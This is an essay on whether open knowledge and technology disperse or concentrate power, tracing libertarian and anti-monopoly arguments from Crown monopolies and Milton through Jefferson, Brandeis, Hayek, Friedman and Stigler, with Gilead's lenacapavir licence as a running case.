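# Does open knowledge and technology reduce or increase the danger of concentrated power? Libertarian and anti-monopoly arguments

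## What is meant by openness, by concentrated power, and by the two traditions?

Knowledge and technology give power to the people who hold them, and political writers have long disagreed about how widely both should spread. Some hold that a technology is dangerous simply because one government or one firm controls it, and that the remedy is to let everyone have it. Others answer that some technologies are destructive, and that wide access gives them to people who will do harm. People have had this argument over printing, patents, encryption, firearms, biology, software and, most recently, AI models. It is especially prominent in two traditions. Libertarians treat individual liberty and voluntary exchange as basic and the state as the main threat to them. Anti-monopoly writers treat monopoly, whether a firm built it or a state granted it, as a political danger as well as an economic cost.

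Both "openness" and "concentrated power" have several meanings, and people often misunderstand each other's arguments because they use the terms differently. For example, a country can publish everything about a technology and still forbid its use, and a firm can sell 90% of some product but have little power over anyone.

### Four kinds of openness

In general, knowledge or technology is open when people outside the group that made or holds it may learn, use, copy or change it. Pomerantz and Peek (2016), in *Fifty shades of open*, traced the word "open" through software, scholarship, education and government, and found that it referred variously to legal rights, access, use and transparency. It helps to separate four conditions when discussing power.

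Publication means that anyone can find out how a thing works. Legal freedom means that anyone may make, use, alter and pass on the thing without asking permission. For example, the GNU General Public License, which the Free Software Foundation developed in 1989, lets users run, study, modify and distribute a program. Possession means having a tool that works, such as a dose in the clinic or a program on one's own machine. Transparency means that outsiders can see what the powerful are doing, such as which contracts they sign and what prices they charge.

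One drug can be open in some of these ways and closed in others. Gilead Sciences, an American company, developed lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for six months at a time. The drug's chemistry is public because an inventor must describe an invention to get a patent, and the patent office publishes the description.

But Gilead's patents restrict who can make the drug. According to *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025), a brief from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the patents begin to expire in 2034, and Gilead could hold off competitors until 2037 or later. In October 2024 Gilead allowed six manufacturers in Egypt, India and Pakistan to make copies for 120 countries and territories, without royalties. It left out 26 middle-income countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, where volunteers had taken part in the trials. Argentina's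 patent office rejected two of Gilead's patents, which removed part of the legal barrier. But the licence reserves every country off the list to Gilead, so the six manufacturers may still be unable to sell in Argentina.

A licence also does not ensure that patients receive the drug. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave tentative approval to the first generic injection, from Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, at a promised price of $40 per person per year, compared with Gilead's American price of $28,218. People starting the injection must also take four tablets over the first two days, and *Lenacapavir* (2026), published by the cheaper-drugs campaign Make Medicines Affordable, found no public plan for supplying them. One generic manufacturer told the campaigners that it did not intend to make the tablets and assumed that others would. Another was still months from applying for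 approval. Gilead held that it had granted the licences and that supply was now up to the licensees. The campaigners fear that in 2027 warehouses will hold lawful, affordable injections that clinics cannot give to new patients.

The formula and the licence are public, but the price is not. Gilead put the full licence on its website, so MSF could criticise it clause by clause. When MSF wrote, Gilead had not disclosed what it would charge outside the United States. In September 2026 Gilead and the Pan American Health Organization announced an agreement to supply Latin America and the Caribbean. Make Medicines Affordable objected in *A pathway is not access* (2026) that the announcement contained no price, volumes or delivery dates.

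The same gap appears in government. In the 1950s, American newspaper editors and their allies in Congress used "open government" to mean that officials must let the public see what they were doing. Half a century later, the phrase also covered publishing bus timetables in a format that computers can read. *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"* gives the example of Budapest and Szeged, which published their transit schedules this way while Hungary's national government was becoming less accountable. The essay warns that governments can take credit for accountability when they have delivered only convenient data. AI developers can be partly open in other ways. For example, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that developers can release a model's trained parameters but keep back the training data.

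### Three kinds of concentration

Economists usually call a market concentrated when a few firms have a large share of it. Market share is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to power. John Bates Clark, an American economist who wrote about the industrial trusts, was willing to tolerate large ones so long as competitors could still enter. White quotes Clark's test in *From Antimonopoly to Antitrust*: "Can the rival safely appear or can he not?" A firm with most of the customers passes this test if it would lose them the next year by raising its prices.

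Exclusive access means having a capability that others need, or could be harmed by, but do not have. It need not involve a market, since an intelligence agency that alone can break a cipher has exclusive access even if it sells nothing. How much power exclusive access gives depends on how badly people need the capability and how good the substitutes are. Gilead controls the price and timing of lenacapavir until generic versions arrive, but a health ministry that dislikes its terms can still buy daily pills or cabotegravir, another long-acting injection.

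Concentrated power is the ability of one person, firm, state or small group to impose its will on many others who cannot resist, leave or replace it. It does not require a large share of any market. An American planter before the Civil War sold a tiny fraction of the world's cotton but had almost unlimited power over the people he enslaved. In *Democracy and the American Antimonopoly Tradition*, Crane and Novak (2023) include the Southern "slaveocracy", along with land monopolies and industrial trusts, among the concentrations of power that Americans came to see as private governments. They cite the legal historian Willard Hurst, who thought that no holders of organised power should be the judges of how they use it or to what end. Philosophers of the republican school use the word "domination" for subjection to such power, even when its holder leaves people alone.

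The distinctions matter for interpreting evidence. A finding that shared patents brought new firms into an industry is evidence about market share. The new firms may benefit customers without making a ruler, an employer or a dominant firm any easier to resist.

### The libertarian and anti-monopoly traditions

Libertarians take individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, they hold that others may force a person to respect his neighbours' liberty but not to serve their good, or even his own. They defend private property and freedom of contract as firmly as freedom of religion, and usually regard many forms of economic regulation as violations of rights. They disagree about how large a state is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range from those who would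 replace government with private protection services to classical liberals, who accept that the state may provide public goods and perhaps some welfare. There is also a left wing, with roots among nineteenth-century anarchists such as Lysander Spooner, which sees the state as the means by which a dominant class plunders everyone else.

The anti-monopoly tradition is older than the United States. Sir Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English jurist, held that all monopolies violated Magna Carta. Thomas Jefferson and George Mason wanted a clause against them in the American Constitution, and according to Truth on the Market's *The Forgotten Strand of the Anti-Monopoly Tradition in Anglo-American Law* (2021), six states wanted similar provisions. With industrialisation, private trusts became the main target. By 1914 Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, was writing of a "curse of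 bigness" in both large corporations and large government. Crane and Novak deny that the tradition has a single doctrine, but they find in it a persistent conviction that unaccountable power, including private power, endangers self-government. Antitrust law, the statutes against cartels and monopolising firms, is only one of the tradition's instruments.

The two traditions agree about privileges granted by the state, and for a long time they were hardly distinct. Crane (2018) explains in *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics* that until the late nineteenth century, Americans who attacked "monopoly" mostly meant an exclusive right granted by a government. Spooner, whom libertarians claim as an ancestor, tried to start a rival to the US Post Office and appealed to the popular dislike of monopoly for support. John, in *Reframing the Monopoly Question*, describes opposition to monopoly as the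 default at the federal level, with an exception for authors and inventors. The early republic was thus readiest to grant exclusive rights over knowledge, and libertarians still disagree about whether these rights are property or privilege.

The two traditions disagree about private monopolies that have no legal protection. Many libertarians, and the Chicago School of economists and lawyers whose ideas reshaped American antitrust law from the late 1970s, hold that monopoly profits attract rivals, so a monopoly without legal barriers to entry soon erodes. Gary Becker, an economist of that school, argued in 1958 that it might be better to leave even a harmful monopoly alone, because the political failings of regulation could do more damage. Anti-monopolists think this underrates the effect of private wealth on politics before rivals appear. In 1950 Senator Estes Kefauver warned that further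 industrial concentration would lead to a government takeover, and so to fascism or socialism. On that view, small-government conservatives also have good reason to fear monopoly.

People's views do not always match these labels. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who greatly influenced libertarians, saw a role for antitrust law because he thought unfettered corporate power threatened personal liberty. The belief that only the state can make a monopoly last can also justify breaking one up. On this view, a lasting monopoly must have state support, so breaking it up restores the market. This is how Crane explains the Reagan administration's break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1982: William Baxter, the official responsible, was convinced that AT&T was exploiting its status as a regulated monopolist to stifle competition. A weakness of this reasoning is that it is hard to refute, because almost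 any large firm holds patents or has had a subsidy, and a critic can always name one of these as the hidden support.

The other disagreement is about whether the law may make owners share. Anti-monopolists have long relied on common carriage, the duty of a carrier to serve all customers on equal terms, and on interconnection mandates, which require the owner of a network to let rivals connect to it. The equivalent for inventions is compulsory licensing, a legal order that makes a patent holder let others use an invention, free or for a set fee. Malaysia issued a compulsory licence for a hepatitis C drug in 2017, and Colombia issued one for an HIV drug in 2024. MSF notes that Gilead left both countries off its lenacapavir list. Libertarians who regard the thing being shared as property think each of these measures forces one person to serve another's ends. Those who regard a patent as a state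 favour may think a compulsory licence only withdraws part of that favour.

### Abuse by the few and misuse by the many

The dispute about openness concerns two dangers. One is abuse by the few, in which people with exclusive access to a technology use it to rule, exploit or silence everyone else. The other is misuse by the many, in which someone who obtained a technology through broad access deliberately uses it to cause harm.

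Reducing one danger can increase the other. To keep a technology from those who would misuse it, somebody must decide who may have it, watch where it goes and punish leaks. Whoever does this is a gatekeeper, with power over the people they can refuse. Gilead's licence shows some of the controls involved, although its purpose is to keep cheap copies inside the permitted countries rather than to stop crime. Every pack must carry a unique identifier. Resellers must pass on the names and addresses of the health facilities they supply, and Gilead may terminate the licence of a manufacturer that breaches the rules. MSF fears that some patients will avoid treatment because they worry about who can trace them. Opening a technology removes such controls for honest and dishonest users alike, and nobody can recall a design already in circulation.

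Wide access to a destructive technique alarms people who worry about misuse because more holders mean more chances for someone to use it. Suppose that each holder has a one in ten thousand chance of using it for mass harm in a given year, and that the holders act independently. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten holders and about 63 percent for ten thousand. This calculation leaves out the case for wide access. Ten holders who face no rival may be far more likely to misuse the technique than the calculation assumes, and they can do more damage because nobody else has the means to counter them. Wide access also equips people who want to build defences.

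The two dangers, concentrated power and misuse, therefore do not always trade off. It is hard to hurt anyone with lenacapavir, so spreading the means to make it weakens an exclusive supplier while adding almost no risk of misuse. A badly run gatekeeper can fail to prevent either danger, turning away honest applicants while thieves still get copies. Someone can accept that both dangers are real and still favour publishing recipes for drugs and keeping recipes for pathogens secret. People who agree on all of this may still disagree about a particular technology because they differ on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

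Another group denies that openness disperses power at all. Their argument rests on complementary assets, the other things someone needs to profit from an open technology, such as factories, computing power, data, customers or legal staff. The Hungarian timetables were free to everyone, but Google already had the map and the users, and could add the timetables to its route planner. Such a firm gains more from a free resource than a newcomer who must first build the rest. If these critics are right about a given technology, opening it leaves the few who hold power as strong as before, or stronger, and no dispersal of power offsets whatever misuse follows.

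## Why do opponents of monopoly see exclusive control of knowledge as a political danger?

Opponents of monopoly have objected to exclusive control of knowledge for about four centuries, partly because of high prices. They also feared that people who control what others may make, print or know would gain influence over government, which would then protect their position. The argument developed in England, where the Crown gave and sold exclusive rights to whole trades.

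### Crown monopolies and the Stationers' Company

Elizabeth I granted monopolies partly to encourage industry, but also to raise money and reward courtiers, according to Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624* (2008). In 1598 she gave Edward Darcy the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards for 21 years. A court held the grant void in 1603. Her successor, James I, suspended her monopolies and then issued new ones. In 1624, after years of petitions from the House of Commons, Parliament passed a law officially titled the *Statute of Monopolies 1623*.

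Parliament declared void every grant of an exclusive right to buy, sell, make or use anything in the realm. It allowed the first inventor of a new manufacture a monopoly of up to fourteen years, provided that nobody else was already using the invention and that the monopoly did not raise prices at home, hurt trade or cause general inconvenience. The novelty requirement matters politically because a monopoly on a new machine takes away nothing the inventor's neighbours already had, whereas Darcy's grant took a trade away from people who already made cards.

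Parliament also exempted grants over printing, along with those for gunpowder and cannon. Deazley thinks this was because James wanted to keep control of political news, for which the war on the Continent had created a large demand. In 1621 the Crown gave two publishers, Nicholas Bourne and Nathaniel Butter, a monopoly of printed news on condition that a royal licenser read everything first. Charles I banned such newspapers in 1632 at the request of the Spanish ambassador. A king can supervise a few publishers more easily than many, and publishers with a valuable privilege have a reason to stay in his favour.

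The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, had a similar bargain on a larger scale. According to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, a publisher obtained the copyright in an approved book by paying sixpence to enter it in the Company's register. A decree also restricted printing presses to twenty master printers in London, the King's printer and two university printers. These controls collapsed in July 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced them. Dobranski's *Principle and Politics* reports 625 published items for 1639 and 3,666 for 1642.

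In June 1643 Parliament restored licensing. It authorised officers of the Stationers' Company to search for unlicensed presses, wreck them and arrest authors and printers, breaking open doors if anyone resisted. They could use the same powers against people who reprinted books belonging to the Company or its members. In the preamble Parliament complained of seditious pamphlets and of printers who had pirated the Company's most profitable titles. The same officers now enforced censorship and protected the Company's trade, and they had a financial interest in the result.

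The poet John Milton attacked the order the following year in *Areopagitica*. He suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of book-selling" had obtained it to dominate their neighbours, though he admitted he was relying on what people in the trade had told him. The preamble makes his suspicion plausible but does not prove who was behind the order.

Milton's broader argument was that it harms a country to get its knowledge through a few people. A licenser's commission obliges him to approve only what most people already believe, so existing errors survive. Rulers are also more easily misinformed if a few people control printing. Milton called the licensers an "oligarchy of twenty ingrossers", after the dealers who bought up goods to create a shortage.

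Milton objected to making everyone get permission before publishing, but he did not want complete openness. He accepted each publisher's right to his own "copy", would have let the authorities burn libellous books after publication, and opposed tolerating Catholicism.

### Jefferson and Madison on monopolies for inventors

The American founders argued about whether it was safe to grant monopolies even to inventors. Thomas Jefferson asked for a "restriction against monopolies" in a December 1787 letter to James Madison, which Barefoot (2012) discusses in *Thomas Jefferson and the Missing Right of Humanity*. The new Constitution contained no such restriction, and it allowed Congress to grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times. In a July 1788 letter printed in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, Jefferson conceded that the hope of a temporary monopoly encourages ingenuity,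 but he judged the benefit "too doubtful" to outweigh that of a general ban.

Madison's reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson, 17 October 1788*, agreed that monopolies were among the greatest nuisances in government. But he thought monopolies on books and inventions were too valuable to give up altogether, and suggested that the public keep a right to abolish each one at a price stated in the grant. He also thought the danger was smaller in America than elsewhere, because monopolies are "sacrifices of the many to the few" and the many are unlikely to sacrifice their own interests where they hold power. He was more afraid that they would use that power to sacrifice the interests of the few.

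This reassurance depends on the public noticing what a monopoly costs them and acting on it. Suppose a privilege costs each of ten million people one dollar a year and brings its owner ten million dollars. The owner has good reason to hire lawyers and lobby legislators, while none of the ten million would spend a day opposing him to save a dollar. This is how a small group can win favours from a government that answers to a majority, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

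By August 1789 Jefferson had accepted monopolies for authors and inventors, if the law fixed a maximum term, but he remained sure that they were not a natural right. In 1813 Isaac McPherson asked him about Oliver Evans's patent on flour-mill machinery. Congress had revived the expired patent by a special law. Jefferson wrote in *To Isaac McPherson Monticello, August 13, 1813* that he had wanted to see inventions encouraged but regretted what had followed, and that he thought applying the new law retrospectively was contrary to natural right.

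Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson* that a person can keep an idea to himself, but cannot take it back once he has told others. Sharing it also leaves him with no less of it. Jefferson compared this to someone lighting a candle from his, who "receives light without darkening me." Economists now call such goods non-rival. Land and tools need property rules to settle who may use them, because two people cannot plough the same strip at once. Jefferson concluded that ideas need no such rule. He thought society could grant inventors an exclusive right to the profits as an encouragement, or decline to, without giving anyone grounds for complaint.

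Jefferson's argument is sound about the use of an idea, but it doesn't address the advantage of being the only person who has it. A general who has broken the enemy's cipher loses much of his advantage when the enemy finds out, even though he still knows everything he knew before. Jefferson also gave little evidence. He said that countries without patents were "as fruitful as England in new and useful devices", but offered no count.

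### Macaulay on copyright

In 1841 Thomas Noon Talfourd, a lawyer and member of Parliament, proposed to extend copyright to sixty years after an author's death. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay opposed him in *A Speech Delivered in the House of Commons*. Macaulay agreed that writers needed to be paid, for a political reason. Without copyright they would rely on patronage from ministers and nobles, and he could imagine nothing worse for their independence. He therefore defended copyright as a necessary evil, "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", which should last no longer than its purpose required.

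He objected to the bill because the tax grows with the length of the copyright while the bounty hardly grows at all. A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a book earns the same sum every year, its author lives for thirty years after publication, and money earns 5 percent interest. Extending copyright from twenty years after the author's death to sixty makes readers pay for ninety years instead of fifty, an increase of 80 percent. But it raises the value of the whole income on the day of publication by only about 8 percent, because the extra payments are so far off.

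Macaulay also feared that copyright owners would suppress books. An heir who disliked a book might refuse to reprint it, as Macaulay thought Samuel Richardson's pious grandson would have done with Richardson's novels. He worried more about books around which parties and churches had formed. If an enemy of the Methodists acquired the copyright in John Wesley's works, he could keep a sect of perhaps half a million people from buying their own hymns and doctrines. Macaulay said such a grievance could shake the foundations of government.

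According to Hansard's *House Of Commons*, Talfourd replied that the danger of suppression also existed under the existing copyright term, and that an earlier extension had not made books more expensive. He spoke of Wordsworth, whose poems had begun to sell just as their copyright was running out. The House rejected the bill by 45 votes to 38, and Parliament passed a smaller extension the next year. Macaulay had shown that an heir would have the power to suppress a book, but he had no example of an heir using that power against a religious or political movement.

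### Brandeis on knowledge, publicity and size

Louis Brandeis, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1916, brought these concerns into industrial-age law. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Associated Press, a cooperative that supplied more than 800 daily papers, sued a rival that served about 400 for copying its news from public bulletin boards and early editions and reselling it. The Court's majority treated this as unfair competition.

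Brandeis dissented, arguing that something is not property merely because it cost money to produce and has a market value. The general rule, he wrote, is that knowledge and ideas become "free as the air to common use" once their holder has voluntarily communicated them. Patents and copyrights are exceptions that the law makes for reasons of public policy. Anyone who follows a pioneer into a new market profits from the pioneer's work, and the law encourages him to do so.

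Brandeis admitted that copying without payment was unjust. But he thought that a new right to exclude people from news would affect the whole public, and that a court could not attach suitable conditions to it. Foreign governments had barred the International News Service from their cables during the war, so about 400 papers had lost one way of getting war news. He suggested that a legislature might protect a news agency only if the agency agreed to supply every paper at reasonable rates.

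The later history of the Associated Press (AP) gave some support to his worry. Its bylaws let member newspapers keep local rivals out, and a rejected paper could join only if four-fifths of the members voted to admit it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* reports that by 1942 AP members had 96 percent of the circulation of morning dailies. Critics such as the novelist Upton Sinclair accused the AP of slanting its reports on strikes and race relations to favor its large members' business interests. The Supreme Court struck down the bylaws in 1945.

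Brandeis also wanted to make powerful people disclose what they knew. In *Other People's Money* (1914) he described how investment bankers used the public's savings to control railways, insurers and industrial firms. He proposed a law requiring them to tell investors what commission they took when they sold a company's shares or bonds. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," he wrote. Disclosure helps only people who can act on what they learn. An investor who reads about an excessive commission can decline to invest, but a worker in a town with one employer may have no other place to work.

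Openness can also help sellers to collude. In 1921 the Court ruled against an association of hardwood producers with 465 mills that shared figures on prices and output. Most of the justices saw an attempt to raise prices. Brandeis dissented again, because the reports were public and gave isolated mills information that large firms could gather for themselves. He accepted that prices might rise but was more concerned about coercion, which the Knight Institute notes he linked to dominance: "Wherever a dominant position has been attained, restraint necessarily arises." However, when sellers publish their prices, they can also see who is undercutting the others and press that seller to stop.

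Brandeis's case against very large firms followed from the same view of power. He told a federal commission in 1915 that they made "industrial absolutism" possible. Their workers could vote in elections but had no say over the decisions that governed most of their waking lives, and he doubted that people could live this way and remain free citizens. In 1933, defending a Florida tax on chain stores, he wrote that some corporations had grown powerful enough to dominate the state. He also believed that firms became inefficient beyond a certain size, which made his position easier to hold. Someone who thinks large firms are efficient must decide how much prosperity to give up for political independence.

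### Böhm and the German ordoliberals

Franz Böhm, a German lawyer, reached similar conclusions from Germany's experience with cartels. German courts had enforced cartel agreements since 1897, so a firm that promised its rivals not to cut prices could be sued for breaking that promise. Böhm worked in the cartel section of the economics ministry in the 1920s and later helped to found the ordoliberal school, which held that a free market needs a state strong enough to keep it competitive. He called competition the most ingenious instrument in history for stripping people of power. A seller with many rivals cannot dictate terms to his customers, even if he wants to, because they can buy from someone else.

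Unlike Brandeis, Böhm did not dislike size in itself. He worried less about a large firm that customers could easily leave than about a group of small firms that had agreed not to compete. He also feared a state that handed out favours case by case, because every industry would then organise to demand them. As a member of the West German parliament, he pressed for a strict ban on cartels. Industry fought it for years, and the 1957 law contained many exemptions.

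### How control leads to influence

These writers had different monopolies in mind, but they describe much the same cycle. Exclusive control keeps rivals out, so its holder earns more than he could under competition. The money, or the position itself, gives him political influence, which he uses to obtain rules that protect or extend his control.

The link between exclusive control and high returns has the best evidence. Gilead's US price for lenacapavir is about 700 times what the first generic manufacturer has promised to charge. But exclusive rights do not always bring high returns, since a patent on something nobody wants earns nothing and a good substitute limits what the owner can charge.

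The claim that high returns bring political influence rests mostly on argument. Hartmann Report's *The Founders Challenge Monopoly* quotes Adam Smith's warning that a legislator who thwarted monopolists could expect "the most infamous abuse and detraction". In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect the few firms that control AI's chips, cloud computing and models to gain outsized political influence from their wealth, and to entrench themselves if governments wait to regulate. They infer this from the structure of the market and do not measure it. Monopolists can also gain influence by being useful to the government, as the Stationers were to Parliament because they could police the press.

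Governments have extended exclusive rights for people who already held them, as Parliament did for the Stationers in 1643 and Congress did for Evans. In 1998, after lobbying by Disney and other owners, Congress added twenty years to existing American copyrights, although a longer term could not encourage authors who had already died to write more. These examples cannot establish how often this happens, and Parliament has also done the opposite. It abolished most monopolies in 1624 and rejected Talfourd's copyright bill in 1841. To show that profits from exclusive rights led to favourable laws, a historian would have to trace one holder's profits into political spending and from there to a change in the law. The control that Evans and the Stationers held and the laws that favoured them are documented, but the role of money is a guess.

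### The case for temporary monopoly

Defenders of patents answer that without exclusive rights there would be less knowledge to share. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and $1 a dose to make. If anyone can copy it immediately, competition pushes the price towards $1, and the developer cannot recover the $1 billion. Investors who foresee this will not pay for the research. On this view, a patent solves the problem by letting the developer charge users more for some years.

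Patents also require inventors to disclose their methods. An inventor who cannot get a patent may keep the method secret, and a secret can last much longer than the twenty years that patents now usually run. This argument is strongest for processes that a firm can hide inside a factory, and weaker for products such as drugs, which a competent chemist can buy and analyse. Patents can also disperse power, since an inventor with no factory can license an idea to a large manufacturer without losing ownership of it.

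The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which destroy established firms instead of just reducing their profits. In his view, large firms with some protection from rivals can pay for research and survive its failures, so an economy of small competitors selling at cost might have lower prices today but be poorer in twenty years. He also thought the dominance of large firms was temporary, because the next innovation would end it.

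In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a weakness in this argument. A monopolist who earns $100 million from an old process and would earn $150 million from a new one gains only $50 million by inventing it. A newcomer who took the whole market with the new process would gain the full $150 million. The monopolist therefore has less reason to do research, even though it may have more money for it. Schumpeter's claim that dominance is temporary also assumes that established firms cannot use the law to delay their replacements, which anti-monopoly writers expect them to do. Schumpeter himself saw a political risk in giant firms, which he expected to prepare the way for socialism by displacing the small owners who had defended private property.

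Most anti-monopoly writers accept that inventors need some reward, and try to limit the power that comes with it. In 1624 Parliament set a maximum term and a test of public harm, and Brandeis suggested a duty to supply everyone. Compulsory licensing is another such limit, and economists have measured its effects on later invention. Madison's proposal of a buy-out price deals most directly with lobbying, because an owner whom the public can buy out at a fixed price has little reason to spend money defending a right worth no more than that. But if the invention proves far more valuable than anyone expected, the owner has a strong reason to persuade the government not to buy.

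## Why do many libertarians favour open technology, and where do they disagree?

Libertarians share the anti-monopoly writers' fear that people with exclusive rights will use the government to protect those rights. Most conclude that officials should have fewer privileges to hand out, and that people should be free to use a technology without asking permission. Their main arguments come from economists and philosophers who were writing about planning, science and regulation rather than openness, and some of these arguments support openness less well than others.

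### Hayek on scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning. He pointed out that much useful knowledge is not scientific. A shipper may make a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities. Nobody can send all this knowledge to a central board, because it goes out of date quickly and compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who gets the wider information he needs from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why.

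A body that licenses the uses of a technology has the same problem as central planners. To decide well, it would have to know what each applicant could do with the technology, including things the applicant has not thought of yet. It will turn down some valuable uses, and nobody will find out what they would have been worth. Private gatekeepers have the same problem. Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, because it leaves the planning to an organised industry.

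Hayek's argument is weaker when the danger is one rare catastrophe. He described people constantly making small adjustments as prices change. A laboratory that accidentally releases a lethal virus cannot adjust afterwards, and the price it paid for its equipment did not include the harm to strangers. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, such as how a virus spreads. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a government could ban certain poisons without damaging competition.

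However, some of the knowledge needed to prevent a catastrophe is local. A colleague or supplier is more likely than a ministry to notice that a technician has started ordering strange materials. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to a board that judges applicants one by one, but a much weaker objection to a general rule that private citizens may not keep smallpox, because officials can enforce that rule without knowing anyone's plans.

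Whether licensing a technique is worthwhile can depend on how likely a disaster would be without it. Suppose a thousand people could each gain $1 million a year from the technique, and a licensing board wrongly refuses 30 percent of them. The refusals cost $300 million a year. Suppose also that licensing removes all risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of that disaster was one in ten thousand, licensing saves an average of $100 million a year, which is less than it costs, but if the chance was one in a thousand, it saves $1 billion. If no such disaster has ever happened, neither the users nor the board can learn the right figure from experience.

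### Polanyi on scientific discovery

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made a similar case about research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a team assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If a supervisor directs every move, the whole team slows to the speed of one person. But if the helpers work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever somebody else adds a piece. Polanyi thought scientists cooperate in this last way, by reading one another's published results.

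Polanyi supported this with an episode from 1945, when the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped to draw up the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the exercise. This is weak evidence against central direction, since the Royal Society could only advise. Central direction succeeded in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret under military control. But the project's leaders knew what they wanted to build, whereas Polanyi was writing about research whose results nobody can foresee.

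In January 1945 a BBC radio panel asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Seven months later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and Polanyi regarded the bomb as an application of the theory. He took their failure to foresee it as evidence that nobody can steer science towards useful results. Steering it away from dangerous ones is just as hard, so a censor would often suppress the wrong papers. For the same reason, scientists cannot be sure that the basic research they publish is harmless.

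Polanyi accepted that governments can stop research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, citing the Soviet Union's twenty-five-year halt to genetics. His argument is about shaping research, so it does not show that an attempt to end a dangerous line of research would fail. He also wanted strong gatekeepers within science, and thought referees should reject implausible papers even though they would sometimes suppress good work. He defended open publication among scientists who judge one another, which is much narrower than giving everyone access to every tool.

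The economist Deirdre McCloskey (2024) extends the case to the whole economy in *Equality of Permission*. She credits the freedom to try new ideas, places and kinds of work with raising average world income by 2,500 to 3,000 percent since the eighteenth century, though economic historians still dispute the causes of that growth. She gives less credit to science, which she says "as often armed Big Brother" as it helped his subjects. In her view, people's freedom to act on what they know matters more than the spread of knowledge.

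### Friedman on economic and political power

Milton Friedman (1962) wrote more directly about concentrated power, arguing in *Capitalism and Freedom* that political power is hard to divide. A large country can hardly have more than one outstanding leader, and when central government gains power, local government usually loses it. By contrast, a large country can have many millionaires, because some people can become wealthy without making others poorer. Wealthy people can resist the government if they are independent of it.

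Friedman illustrated this with the example of a campaigner for capitalism in a socialist country. The state employs everyone, so the campaigner needs its tolerance to earn a living. He also needs money for meetings and pamphlets, and the only rich people are senior officials. A socialist in a capitalist country can look for a few wealthy sympathisers, and Friedman said such people had usually paid for radical movements.

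Friedman admitted that private enterprise does not guarantee political freedom. He listed Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and tsarist Russia as countries that had private enterprise but not political freedom. Owners can check a government only if they are willing to oppose it, and many find it more profitable to cooperate. Friedman was also troubled that the American government had become almost the only customer of many firms in defence, space and research. Such firms may be unable to defy the government even if they own advanced technology.

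Friedman's argument supports private ownership by many separate people more clearly than it supports openness. Three rich firms that keep their methods secret might resist a government better than three hundred small ones that share them. Like Becker, Friedman was also inclined to leave a private monopoly unregulated where that was tolerable, partly because producers tended to gain control of their regulators.

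Friedman distrusted the powers that governments use against large firms. In April 1962, U.S. Steel cancelled a price rise after President Kennedy's administration threatened reprisals ranging from antitrust suits to examining executives' tax reports. Friedman thought this showed how much of the power needed for a police state already existed. An anti-monopolist could reply that nobody had elected U.S. Steel to set the price of steel, but officials who can break up a firm can also threaten to do so for other reasons.

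### Regulators who serve the industry or themselves

Public choice economists study politics on the assumption that voters and officials pursue their own interests, much as people do in markets. In 1971 George Stigler, a colleague of Friedman's at Chicago, applied this approach to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He relied on Olson's point that a small group of producers can organise more easily than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

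Stigler also explained why industries often seek limits on entry rather than cash. New firms would enter to share a cash subsidy, but a licensing rule keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

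Stigler then compared truck weight limits across the states. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where rail freight travelled longer distances, over which trucks competed less effectively. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials simply wanted to prevent damage. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results suggest that interest groups had considerable influence, but not that they decided everything.

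An essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming. Stigler held that his theory also explained regulations that clearly hurt an industry, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Congress ended the airline board's control over routes in 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change. Regulators do not always favour the biggest firms, either. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

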